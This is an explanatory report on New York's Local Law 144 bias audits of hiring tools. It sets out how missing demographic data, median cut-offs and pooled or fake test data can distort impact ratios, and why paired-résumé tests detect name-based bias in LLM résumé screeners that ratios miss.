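Few of the audits that employers publish in New York allow such checks. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and could not identify the job or type of position in 62% of them.

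Gerchick and colleagues think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably all published figures from the same analyses of HireVue tools. The city's rules on pooling would allow this, but an applicant to one of these companies can't tell how much of the data came from that company. Shared analyses also mean that the 116 audits are not all independent evidence.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. None of these low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone. A full New York audit has 23 ratios, and the small intersectional cells often produce low ones by chance, so the 53% figure does not mean that about half the tools have a real disparity. Gerchick and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wright and colleagues, who found that 4% of individual ratios were below 0.80. If each of 23 ratios had an independent 4% chance of being that low, about 60% of audits would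 contain at least one.

In 54% of the audits, including some of the same ones, a ratio was above 1, which should be impossible under the city's definition. Most of these were DCI Consulting Group's audits of HireVue tools, where the reference group was not always the one with the highest selection rate. Another auditor seems to have chosen the reference group only from groups that made up more than 2% of the data, so a smaller group could have a higher rate.

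About 16% of the reports used test data, and some of that data had little connection to the tool. In at least one audit, the scores came from Python's `random.uniform` function, which picks a random number from a range. The function does not use an applicant's race or sex, so the true ratio is 1, whatever the real tool does. The auditor could bring the observed ratio as close to 1 as they liked by generating more fake applicants. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

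Auditors can be selective with real records too. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts about the law. One said that the city's guidance has almost nothing on how to sample a client's data, and that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that gave "stellar results".

### How far missing data can move a ratio

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. In several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. New York's tables exclude them, so the published ratio is accurate for the whole pool only if the exclusion doesn't change the groups' relative selection rates.

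Gerchick and colleagues calculated how wrong the ratios could be. Suppose a group has a known applicants, of whom s advance, and x other applicants have no demographic data. The group's rate is lowest if all x belong to it and the tool rejected every one of them, and highest if all x belong to it and they all advanced:

lowest rate = s / (a + x)

highest rate = (s + x) / (a + x)

Dividing a group's lowest and highest possible selection rates by the most-selected group's rate gives its lowest and highest possible impact ratios, assuming the most-selected group's rate stays the same.

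For example, if a tool advances 400 of 800 white applicants (50%) and 90 of 200 Black applicants (45%), the published ratio is 0.90. Another 100 applicants did not report their race. If all 100 were Black, the Black selection rate would be between 30% (90/300) and about 63% (190/300), depending on how many of them the tool advanced, and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27.

A less extreme assumption is that the missing applicants have the same racial mix as the others, so 20 of the 100 would be Black. If the tool rejected all 20, the Black rate would be 90/220, or 41%, and the ratio would be 0.82. If all 20 advanced, the ratio would be 1.00.

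Of the impact ratios for which the researchers could calculate a lower bound, 70% had one below 0.80 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the proportional one. Both calculations assume that the tool rejected every missing member of the group, so neither figure is an estimate of how many ratios are really below 0.80. If the missing members of each group advanced at the same rate as the known ones, the published ratio would be correct. But the researchers doubt that missing applicants have the same racial mix as the rest, so the 28% may understate how many ratios are uncertain.

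Under the proportional assumption, the lower bound on the true ratio is the published ratio divided by 1 + m, where m is the number of missing applicants divided by the number of known ones. If the published ratio is 0.90, the true ratio could be below 0.80 once m exceeds 0.125. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had not reported their race, so m is about 1.5. The pooled ratio for Black applicants was published as 0.90, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.36.

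Auditors could narrow these bounds by using the tool's records, which usually show whether an applicant advanced even if the applicant's race is unknown. Suppose that 50 of the 100 missing applicants in the example advanced. In the worst case for Black applicants, all 50 who were rejected were Black and all 50 who advanced were white. The selection rates are then 36% for Black applicants and 53% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.68. The opposite case gives a ratio of 1.19, so the range is still wide, but narrower than 0.60 to 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report the selection rate of people with missing data, which the city doesn't require.

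Groves and colleagues heard that auditors often fill gaps in demographic data by inferring race and sex from names, although the city forbids it. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were men and half were women, like the national population. If an auditor assigned applicants a sex at random in those proportions, the expected impact ratio would be close to 1 however unfair the tool was.

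More accurate guesses can still hide a disparity. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, the tool advances 50% of the men and 35% of the women, and the auditor mislabels a fifth of each sex. The people labelled as men would have a selection rate of 47%, and those labelled as women 38%. The ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.81, which narrowly passes the four-fifths rule.

### Median scores and strict cut-offs

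New York's scoring rate uses the sample median as the cut-off, as if the employer advanced half its applicants. An employer with hundreds of applicants for one job might interview only the top 5%. Two groups can score above the median at the same rate but reach the top 5% at very different rates.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, illustrate this with two groups whose scores follow bell curves with the same average but different widths. Suppose that both groups are the same size and average 50 points, and that their standard deviations are 8 and 12. The selection rates then depend on how many applicants the employer advances:

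| Share of all applicants advanced | Narrower group's rate | Wider group's rate | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94.4% | 85.6% | 0.91 (wider group) |
| 50% (the median) | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 15.3% | 24.7% | 0.62 (narrower group) |
| 10% | 5.6% | 14.4% | 0.39 (narrower group) |
| 5% | 1.8% | 8.2% | 0.22 (narrower group) |

When the cut-off is the median score, the impact ratio is 1.00. When only the top 5% advance, the cut-off is about 67 points, and someone in the group with more spread-out scores is more than four times as likely to advance. Even with a much smaller difference in spread, with standard deviations of 9.5 and 10.5, the ratio is 1.00 at the median but about 0.71 at the top 5%.

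Filippi and colleagues, who worked for Holistic AI, also tested real scores for 77,460 candidates. A recruitment company had trained ten models and passed everyone who scored at least 50 out of 100. For each model, the researchers compared impact ratios at the median score with those at the company's cut-off, once by sex and once by ethnicity. In four of the 20 comparisons, a group's ratio was below 0.80 on one measure but not on the other.

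| Model | Group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the company's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | Black | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| Predictor 2 | Asian | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| Predictor 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| Predictor 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.879 | 0.775 |

The first disagreement is trivial, but the other three are substantial. Using the median would flag a disparity for predictor 2 that largely disappears at the real cut-off, and would miss ratios below 0.80 for predictors 3 and 5. The paper doesn't give the size of each group, so chance may explain some of the difference. The company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where the researchers had expected little disagreement. Results at a top-5% cut-off could differ far more from those at the median.

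The city's first draft of the rule, which compared average scores, was worse. In all four of these cases, no group's ratio of average scores fell below 0.80. That ratio also depends on the scale. Averages of 40 and 50 give 0.80, but adding 100 points to everyone's score would raise it to 0.93 without changing anyone's rank. In *Bias audit laws*, Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues (2024) see some value in the median that replaced the average, because a standard threshold makes audits easier to interpret. But they warn that the median can miss differences or show false ones if employers use other cut-offs.

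Filippi and colleagues propose calculating the impact ratio at every possible cut-off, then reporting the average ratio and the share of cut-offs where the ratio is at least 0.80. For people of two or more ethnicities under predictor 3, the average ratio was 0.83, and the ratio was at least 0.80 at 65% of cut-offs. These measures use much more of the data, but they give equal weight to cut-offs that no employer would choose. The researchers suggest giving more weight to likely cut-offs, and using the employer's own cut-off if the auditor knows it.

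Impact ratios are noisier at a strict cut-off because so few people pass. With 500 applicants in each of two groups and no real disparity, the four-fifths rule alone would raise a false alarm roughly 40% of the time at the top 5%, compared with less than 0.1% at the median. A significance test would prevent most of these false alarms and could still detect large disparities. For example, detecting the gap between 1.8% and 8.2% with 80% power takes only about 180 applicants per group.

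Pooling makes it harder to choose a cut-off, because employers who use the same tool may set different ones. If most applicants for one job score around 70 and most applicants for another score around 40, the pooled median may also fall between the two, and a group's scoring rate will then mainly reflect which job its members applied for.

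## Why a ratio does not show how the tool treats applicants

An impact ratio would not show whether a tool treats similar applicants alike, even if it were calculated for one job with complete demographic records, the employer's real cut-off and thousands of applicants. A group's selection rate depends on both who applied and how the tool assessed them, and the ratio does not separate the two.

### The applicants and the tool

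Suppose an employer could sort its applicants into strong and weak ones. Each group's selection rate would then be:

selection rate = (share who are strong × rate at which the tool advances strong applicants) + (share who are weak × rate at which it advances weak applicants)

The next table compares two tools, each with 200 male and 200 female applicants. Tool A advances 70% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones, regardless of sex. Tool B does the same for men but applies a stricter standard to women.

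| Tool and group | Strong applicants advanced | Weak applicants advanced | Selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A, men | 84 of 120 (70%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 50% | |
| Tool A, women | 42 of 60 (70%) | 28 of 140 (20%) | 35% | 0.70 |
| Tool B, men | 70 of 100 (70%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 45% | |
| Tool B, women | 84 of 150 (56%) | 6 of 50 (12%) | 45% | 1.00 |

Tool A treats equally strong applicants the same, yet it fails the four-fifths rule and its gap is statistically significant. Tool B has a perfect ratio because the women who applied were stronger than the men. If Tool B had applied the men's standard to the women, another 25 women would have advanced. With equally strong men and women, its ratio would be 0.76.

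The Uniform Guidelines address this problem with exceptions for special recruiting, which can lower an employer's ratio, and for discouraging applicants, which can make an employer look fair.

Raghavan and Kim point out that a model with equal selection rates in New York may have unequal rates in Atlanta or Phoenix, so a developer cannot certify a model in general. A developer who chooses the test data can also raise the ratio by adding well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group. In the equal pool, adding 40 well-qualified women would raise Tool B's ratio from 0.76 to 0.84.

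In practice, auditors have no agreed list of strong and weak applicants. They do not need one for a paired-résumé test, in which they submit the same application to the tool twice and change only a cue such as the name.

### An artificial pool of equal applicants

In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan created fictional applicants by adding 80 names associated with Black or white men and women to anonymous résumés. They had three language models rank these applicants against real job descriptions. The applicants in each set were equally qualified, so differences in their ranking should have come from the names.

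In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed those rankings with methods developed for hazards such as nuclear accidents. They compared Black and white men among the top 50 candidates chosen by one model, GritLM. The average impact ratio was 0.763, with a 95% interval from 0.759 to 0.768. Ratios in individual rankings ranged from 0.04 to 1.00, and 55.4% were below 0.80, with an interval from 54.1% to 56.7%.

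The researchers then lowered the threshold for harm from 0.80 to 0.666, a figure they based on statistical significance. The share of harmful rankings fell by about 35 percentage points, to 20.7%, while sampling error accounted for little more than one point in either direction.

A larger uncertainty is whether the simulation resembles real hiring. Wilson and colleagues rate the knowledge behind their estimate as "weak" because the test simplified the choice of models and the variety of résumés and left out human reviewers. Running more rankings would narrow the intervals but would not fix these limitations. They suggest that the chance of harm could be put at between 19.67% and 56.70%, but that range covers only the two thresholds and sampling error, so a forecast for an actual employer would need a wider one.

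The 55.4% also overstates how often race affected the result. The calculation always divides the lower rate by the higher, so differences between individual names can push the ratio below 1 whichever group they favour. In the earlier example of 50 men and 50 women competing for 50 places, chance alone pushed the ratio below 0.80 about 32% of the time. The original study gives better evidence of which group was favoured. It found a significant preference for white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and for Black-associated names in 8.6%.

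### Equal rates and poor choices

A tool that chose applicants at random would have a true impact ratio of 1, as Raghavan and Kim note. The ratio can also be 1 when a tool is competent for one group and random for another. Suppose 100 strong and 100 weak applicants of each sex apply. The tool advances 80 strong men and 20 weak men, but 50 strong women and 50 weak women. Both selection rates are 50%, yet the tool rejects half of the strong women and only a fifth of the strong men. Interviewers would meet far more weak women than weak men, and might conclude that women make worse candidates.

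In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs choose the right people by building pairs of résumés in which one candidate was known to be better. They used LLMs to write résumés that met the requirements of 186 real job descriptions. They then made stronger versions by adding preferred qualifications and weaker ones by removing required qualifications.

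Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of pairs, but many of the nine models did not do so consistently. Larger and newer models generally did better, so today's models may make fewer mistakes. The models also did not reliably abstain when two candidates were equally qualified. These errors would not change an impact ratio if they affected every group equally.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four LLMs on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, after 15 experts had checked the job descriptions and the intended ranking of the candidates. They found little or no bias from names that signalled race, ethnicity or Indian caste, but numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers. When the models compared two résumés, their choice depended on which came first. If a tool shuffles the order, this effect disadvantages each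 group equally often, and the ratio stays at 1.

### Screeners that only look neutral

In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) tested 13 versions of eight free AI platforms for both bias and competence. Webster wrote three fictitious résumés for a highly qualified finance manager, a well-qualified human resources (HR) manager, and a call-centre manager applying for a senior fraud-prevention job without the right background. Three recruiters ranked them in that order.

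Each model rated the résumés from 1 to 100, both without a name and with 18 names signalling Black, Hispanic or white men or women. The effects of the names varied by model and job. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the underqualified candidate 8 to 24 points lower when the résumé had a name, depending on the group. If every name had lowered the rating by the same amount, all the impact ratios would have been 1, but white women's ratings fell much less than those of the other groups.

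Webster then removed the names and submitted each résumé for the other two jobs. A separate test used two résumés from a service-industry worker applying to be a finance director. One was well written, and the other used finance terms nonsensically, for example by mentioning overheard conversations about working capital. The table compares two of the models.

| Test | GPT-4o | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
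| Largest average change for any group when a name was added, finance and HR résumés | 1.6 points | 0.0 points |
| Score for the HR job: HR manager | 83 | 92 |
| Score for the HR job: call-centre manager | 61 | 92 |
| Score for the HR job: finance manager | 24 | 89 |
| Rise in score from nonsensical finance terms | None | 77 points |

Grok 3 gave the call-centre manager the same score as the HR manager for an HR job, and it raised the service worker's score from 15 to 92 because of the finance terms. With a cut-off of 70, it would have advanced all three candidates for the HR job. Yet it looks slightly fairer than GPT-4o when judged on names alone. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality", in which a model appears unbiased because it barely distinguishes between candidates.

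Grok 3 had some ability to judge résumés. It gave the service worker a low score when the finance terms were absent, and its ratings in the name experiment differed between the three résumés. It seems to have responded to business vocabulary more than to relevant experience. GPT-4o was fairly neutral and also good at matching candidates to jobs, so a neutral result does not by itself show that a tool is incompetent.

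The study used only a few résumés and one set of instructions, on consumer chatbots that companies have since replaced with newer models. It shows that a name test can miss this failure, but not how common the failure is in current hiring tools.

### Traits that no table records

If a tool penalises a trait that New York's audit tables leave out, and otherwise treats two equally strong groups alike, the gap between the groups' selection rates is:

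gap = penalty for the trait × difference in how common the trait is between the groups

If the trait is equally common in both groups, the gap is zero however severe the penalty.

For example, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, asked five small LLMs to choose among three candidates with the same name, sex, race and qualifications. One candidate reported a disability, one reported none and one declined to answer. Across about 102,000 trials, every model most often chose the candidate who reported no disability. One model's explanation was that this candidate had built a career "without needing accommodations".

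The models had to choose one of three otherwise identical people, so even a slight preference could decide every trial. The test therefore doesn't show how many disabled applicants a real tool would reject. But if 10% of men and 10% of women disclosed a disability, a tool could reject all of them without changing the ratio between the sexes. An audit would have to record disability to detect this. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tracks disability by using eight versions of each résumé, one for every combination of two sexes, two races and two disability statuses.

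Writing style can also affect scores. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta et al., 2025) compared confident interview answers with hedged versions that had the same content but included phrases such as "I think" and "perhaps". Seven LLMs gave the confident answers an average of 3.28 out of 5 and the hedged answers 2.61, about 20% less. (The abstract gives 25.6%, which is roughly the difference as a percentage of the hedged score.) The models were smaller than the leading ones of the time, and the questions were for software engineering jobs.

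Kharchenko and colleagues treat hedging as a possible source of sex discrimination because women do it more. But in the interview study they cite, women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3, a small difference. Suppose a tool advances 50% of confident applicants and 30% of those who hedge, and that 52% of women and 48% of men hedge. The women's impact ratio would be 0.98. Nearly all the harm would fall on men and women who hedge, and an audit based on that ratio would not detect it.

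An applicant's choice of writing software may also affect how the tool rates them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models rewrite only the opening summaries of 2,245 résumés written before LLMs were common. Each model compared its own summaries with the human ones. Most models chose their own far more often, even after the researchers controlled for writing quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same LLM as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

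The models in that experiment date from around 2024 and were given only the summaries, so the advantage may be smaller when a tool reads the whole résumé. Xu and colleagues reduced the preference by 17% to 63% with simple changes, such as telling the model to ignore who wrote the text. Suppose a tool advances 32% of applicants who use the same LLM as the tool and 20% of the rest. If half of each sex uses it, an audit would find a ratio of 1.00. Even if 70% of men and only 30% of women use it, the ratio is 0.83, which passes.

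Dialect is more closely linked to race, so a penalty for it should partly show up in a racial comparison. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models gave lower hireability ratings to texts in African American Vernacular English than to texts in standard English, and the difference was statistically significant for 14 of them. The models were labelling texts, not screening résumés, and many applicants who speak the dialect would not use it in a résumé. If a fifth of Black applicants did use it, and a tool cut their selection rate from 50% to 25%, the ratio for Black applicants would still be 0.90.

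The evidence on age is weaker. *BiasLab* (2026) tested ten models with opposing statements about whether organisations benefit more from hiring younger or older workers. Nine favoured older workers, mostly by small amounts. Responses to general statements may not predict how a model scores a 58-year-old's résumé. New York's tables would not show an age preference in either direction.

### Leaving the justification for later

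Disparate-impact law starts with outcomes by design. In *Griggs*, the employer applied the same diploma and test requirements to Black and white workers, and the requirements were unlawful because it could not show they were related to the jobs. An analysis that began by treating people with diplomas as the stronger applicants would have assumed what the employer needed to prove. On this view, Tool A's ratio of 0.70 is a valid reason to ask the employer for a validity study, which would test whether the qualities the tool selects for predict good work.

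Raghavan and Kim add that comparing outcomes gives employers a reason to look for other models, since several models may be about equally accurate but some may produce less unequal results than others. This is a good answer to the objection that a low ratio can flag a tool that treats equal applicants equally.

Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer whose procedure has no adverse impact does not need a validity study. The employer would therefore not need one for Tool B, for a tool that chose at random, or for a tool that rejected disabled men and women at the same high rate. Applicants might have claims under other rules, such as those against intentional or disability discrimination, but they would need evidence that the ratio doesn't provide.

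Local Law 144 does not require a validity study, regardless of the ratios. The federal duty to justify a disparity would weaken if courts accepted the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion.

Raghavan and Kim would keep outcome comparisons but require three more checks before an employer uses a tool: how accurate its predictions are, whether they are equally accurate for each group, and whether the same score predicts the same performance in each group. These checks require job performance records, which may reflect managers' bias and do not exist for people the employer never hired.

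Tests that use résumé pairs, like those of Castleman and colleagues, or mismatched résumés, like Webster's, don't require such records. An auditor could run both kinds of test before an employer has screened anyone, but if the tool passed, that would show only that it avoids fairly obvious mistakes.

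## What paired-résumé tests detect that ratios do not

Because the two applications in a paired-résumé test have identical qualifications, the test can detect differences of one or two percentage points in how often a screening tool advances each group. Unless the tool advances very few people, gaps that small leave the impact ratio well above 0.80, and an ordinary significance test needs thousands of applicants to detect them.

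### How the test works

Economists first used the method on human employers, by sending fictitious applications to real job advertisements. To test an LLM, an auditor takes a résumé without a name and makes two copies, one with a name common among White Americans and one with a name common among Black Americans. The tool receives each copy in a separate request, with the same job description and instructions. The auditor repeats this with many résumés, jobs and names, then counts how often the two copies get different decisions. Suppose that 200 pairs produce these results:

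| | Black name advanced | Black name rejected |
|---|---|---|
| White name advanced | 90 pairs | 15 pairs |
| White name rejected | 5 pairs | 90 pairs |

The tool advanced 105 of the 200 résumés with White names (52.5%) and 95 of the 200 with Black names (47.5%). The impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. A z-test that treated the résumés as 400 unrelated applicants would give a z of 1.0, which is far from significant.

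McNemar's test uses only the 20 discordant pairs, in which the two copies got different decisions. Each of the other 180 pairs adds one selection to both groups or one rejection to both, so it can't contribute to the gap. The gap is simply (15 − 5)/200, or five percentage points. If the tool favoured neither group, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b pairs that favour one group and c that favour the other, the test statistic is:

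χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The test statistic is 81/20, or 4.05, which is above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. Twenty coin tosses would split 15 to 5 or more unevenly about 4% of the time.

The result of a paired-résumé test depends on which résumés the auditor chooses, because a name can usually change the decision only for a borderline candidate. In the hiring part of *AgentFairBench*, Anthropic's Haiku model advanced 99.3% of the profiles designed to be clearly strong, 0.2% of the clearly weak ones and 50.7% of the borderline ones. A test of only obvious cases would find few discordant pairs even if the tool were biased.

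The pairing also has to be complete, with each application tested under names from every group being compared. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports an apparent gap of 0.32 points on a five-point scale in one part of its experiment. The schedule had assigned weaker applications to Black names more often than to White names. When the study compared names on the same applications, the gap fell to 0.01.

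### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

The largest of these experiments follows a field study of Fortune 500 employers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) took about 6,000 real US entry-level job advertisements and created four pairs of fictitious applicants for each. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

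The table gives the results for all 14 models. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts and callback rates, with each callback rate treated as the average for the two groups.

| Model | Callback rate | Gap in points (positive favours White names) | 95% interval | Discordant pairs | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 1.82 to 2.43 | 5.8% | 0.98 |
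| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | −0.73 to 0.02 | 9.5% | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 | 3.8% | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 | 15.2% | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.94 to −0.44 | 4.1% | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 | −0.40 to 0.07 | 3.7% | 1.00 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.73 to −0.01 | 8.1% | 0.99 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | −0.61 to 0.27 | 11.7% | 0.99 |
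| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −1.42 to −0.66 | 9.2% | 0.98 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | −0.75 to −0.07 | 6.9% | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −1.32 to −0.73 | 5.6% | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | −0.48 to 0.21 | 7.4% | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.87 to −0.47 | 2.3% | 0.99 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 | 5.9% | 0.98 |

All 14 models would comfortably pass the four-fifths rule, but ten of the gaps are statistically significant. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the White name in 953 discordant pairs and the Black name in 443. Such an uneven split would be practically impossible if the model favoured neither group.

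A gap about as large as Llama-3.1-8B's can fail the rule when callback rates are as low as those of human employers. In a 2004 experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, which Gao and colleagues use as a benchmark, employers called back applicants with White names 50% more often than those with Black names. The gap was 3.2 percentage points, and the impact ratio was 0.67.

The researchers also compared men with women, using 13 of the models and 48,048 pairs for each. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other 12 models significantly favoured women, by between 0.18 points and Claude 3 Haiku's 5.80. At Claude 3 Haiku's callback rate of 25%, a 5.80-point gap gives an impact ratio of about 0.79. This is the only one of the 27 comparisons that the four-fifths rule would flag.

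Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names (seven after a correction for testing 14 models) and four had no significant gap. The researchers suspect a change in alignment training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text, but they did not test this. The evidence about the later models is strong, but the evidence for a trend is weaker because GPT-3.5-turbo is the only older model in the study and was unusually lenient.

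GPT-oss-120b had almost no racial gap, yet it gave the two copies of a résumé different decisions in 11.7% of pairs. It may have reacted to individual names, or its answers may vary at random. Gao and colleagues set the "temperature" to zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness, but *AgentFairBench* sent a model the same request three times at that setting and got two different decisions. An auditor can distinguish the two explanations by submitting each copy more than once.

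### How pairing increases power

If d is the share of discordant pairs and g is the gap, both written as proportions, the number of pairs needed for 80% power is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

Pairing changes only the variance term in the earlier sample-size formula. With unrelated applicants and selection rates near 50%, that term is about 0.50. With pairs it is d − g², where d is the share of discordant pairs and g is the gap in selection rates, so it is about 0.058 when 5.8% of pairs are discordant. Detecting a gap of 2.12 points therefore takes about 1,000 pairs, compared with about 8,700 applicants per group without pairing.

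| Example | Gap in points | Pairs needed | Applicants needed per group without pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo's gap, if its callback rate were 50% | 2.12 | 1,000 | 8,700 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo at its actual callback rate of 91% | 2.12 | 1,000 | 2,850 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.01 | 1,300 | 4,200 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 | 4,000 | 87,000 |

Pairing helps most with Gemma-4-31B because that model nearly always gave both copies the same answer. If a tool made its decisions at random, two copies of one résumé would disagree as often as résumés from two different people, and pairing would not help. The formula also assumes the pairs are independent. Pairs for the same job may not be, so Gao and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole job advertisements.

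An auditor can create 4,000 résumé pairs in an afternoon, while an employer may wait years for 87,000 applicants from each group. *AgentFairBench* puts the cost of a run of 1,080 requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 at about $2.20.

### A ratio and a paired test on the same data

*AgentFairBench* calculates both an impact ratio and a paired test for each combination of model, task and instructions, so the two can be compared directly. For hiring, it uses 24 fictitious profiles, each given six names that signal White, Black and Hispanic men and women. The models decided whether to advance each applicant and scored them from 0 to 100.

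The researchers used a randomization test on the scores because McNemar's test doesn't apply directly to six versions of each profile. The test shuffles each profile's six scores among the six names, recalculates every group's average, and records the difference between the highest and lowest averages. The p-value is roughly the share of 10,000 shuffles that produced a difference at least as large as the observed one. Scores never move between profiles, so a strong profile can't make one group look better than another.

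Of the 34 combinations, the four with significant differences after correction were all in hiring. The table compares them with two results for Haiku.

| Model and instructions | Impact ratio | Corrected p-value of the paired test |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, direct decision | 0.77 | 0.003 |
| Haiku, reasoning before the decision | 0.83 | 0.087 |
| Haiku, direct decision | 0.86 | 1.000 |
| Sonnet, simulated panel discussion | 0.88 | 0.042 |
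| Fable, simulated panel discussion | 0.94 | 0.011 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct decision | 0.97 | 0.005 |

In the one case below 0.80, Sonnet advanced 50.0% of profiles with White men's names and 64.6% with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.774. It judged each of the 24 profiles twice with each group's names, so the difference is seven decisions out of 48. A z-test that treated those decisions as if they came from unrelated applicants would not find the difference significant (z ≈ 1.4). The paired test is much more sensitive, partly because it uses scores rather than only yes-or-no decisions.

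Raising the threshold would not make the ratio agree with the paired test. At 0.87, an auditor would flag both Haiku results, which showed no significant difference in the paired test, and still miss three of the four results that did.

The significant differences were small, between 1.4 and 2.7 points on the 100-point scale. White men's names had the lowest average in all four cases, but the test shows only that the groups differ, not which group differs from the others. With five names per group, a few particular names could also have caused the differences. The researchers calculate that 24 profiles would reveal a large effect 98% of the time but a medium-sized one only 66% of the time. For medium-sized effects, they recommend 36 profiles, with three repetitions of each.

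Vohra and Ravikiran later gave 12 of these profiles to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, under 40 names. The models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, or about one decision in 600. None of the study's 36 planned comparisons, which also covered lending and medical triage, was significant after correction.

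A null result like this is useful only if the test could have found a gap. Vohra and Ravikiran estimate that theirs would have detected a shortlisting gap of about half a percentage point 80% of the time. At the same selection rate, an audit of unrelated applicants would need roughly 177,000 people per group to do the same. When they added artificial disparities to the triage rankings, their analysis recovered large ones accurately but could not reliably distinguish the smallest from zero. This precision applies only to the 12 profiles tested, and a different 12 might include more borderline candidates.

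### Proposals for testing applicant tracking systems

Two proposals from August 2026 would include paired tests in audits of applicant tracking systems, which employers use to collect, rank and manage applications.

In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, propose having an LLM write the résumés. The LLM first writes résumés without personal details, some that suit the job and some that don't, and then adds cues about the applicant. Including unsuitable candidates is a good idea, because a tool can also discriminate by promoting unqualified members of a favoured group.

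One demonstration ranked 100 candidates for each of five jobs. It compared neutral résumés with versions that showed nine combinations of sex, age, distance from work, languages and disability. Between 1.6% and 3.2% of candidates moved into or out of the top ten. All nine impact ratios passed, at 0.84 to 0.92, but a measure of how far candidates moved in the ranking flagged the version that presented everyone as an older woman with a disability.

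The impact ratios that Yashwant and colleagues report show what share of the original top ten stayed there after the cues changed, not how selection rates compare. Each version's 100 candidates competed only with one another, so exactly ten always advanced, and the ratio of selection rates would be 1.00 whatever the cues did. The McNemar's test they apply compares the number of candidates who left the top ten with the number who entered. Those numbers were always equal, so the test could never find a difference.

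Even a cue that halved everyone's score would leave the ranking unchanged. The average change in score would reveal such a penalty, and here it was close to zero for all nine versions. To test whether a cue makes applicants lose their places, an auditor should change one candidate's résumé at a time and rank that candidate against rivals whose résumés are unchanged.

The second proposal, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, starts from real records. It replaces a person's sex, race and age group with those of the advantaged groups, scores the record again and flags any decision that changes. This gives a reviewer a list of individual cases, which no group ratio can provide.

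The main trial used census records, with a model that predicted high incomes standing in for a hiring tool. Reviewing the 5% of decisions whose scores changed most when sex or race was switched found 55% of the people rejected because of those traits, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group membership. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the same rescoring determines who counts as rejected because of those traits. The method would also be harder to apply to an LLM, since a résumé has no single field for sex or race that an auditor could switch.

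### What a name leaves out

A name can suggest social class, familiarity and place of birth as well as race. In *AgentFairBench*, four models and a panel of ten people recognised the intended race of every name. But when asked about place of birth, two of the models judged people with the Hispanic names to be foreign-born in 70% and 100% of their ratings, compared with at most 10% for the Black and White names. A penalty for the Hispanic names could therefore be a penalty for seeming to be an immigrant.

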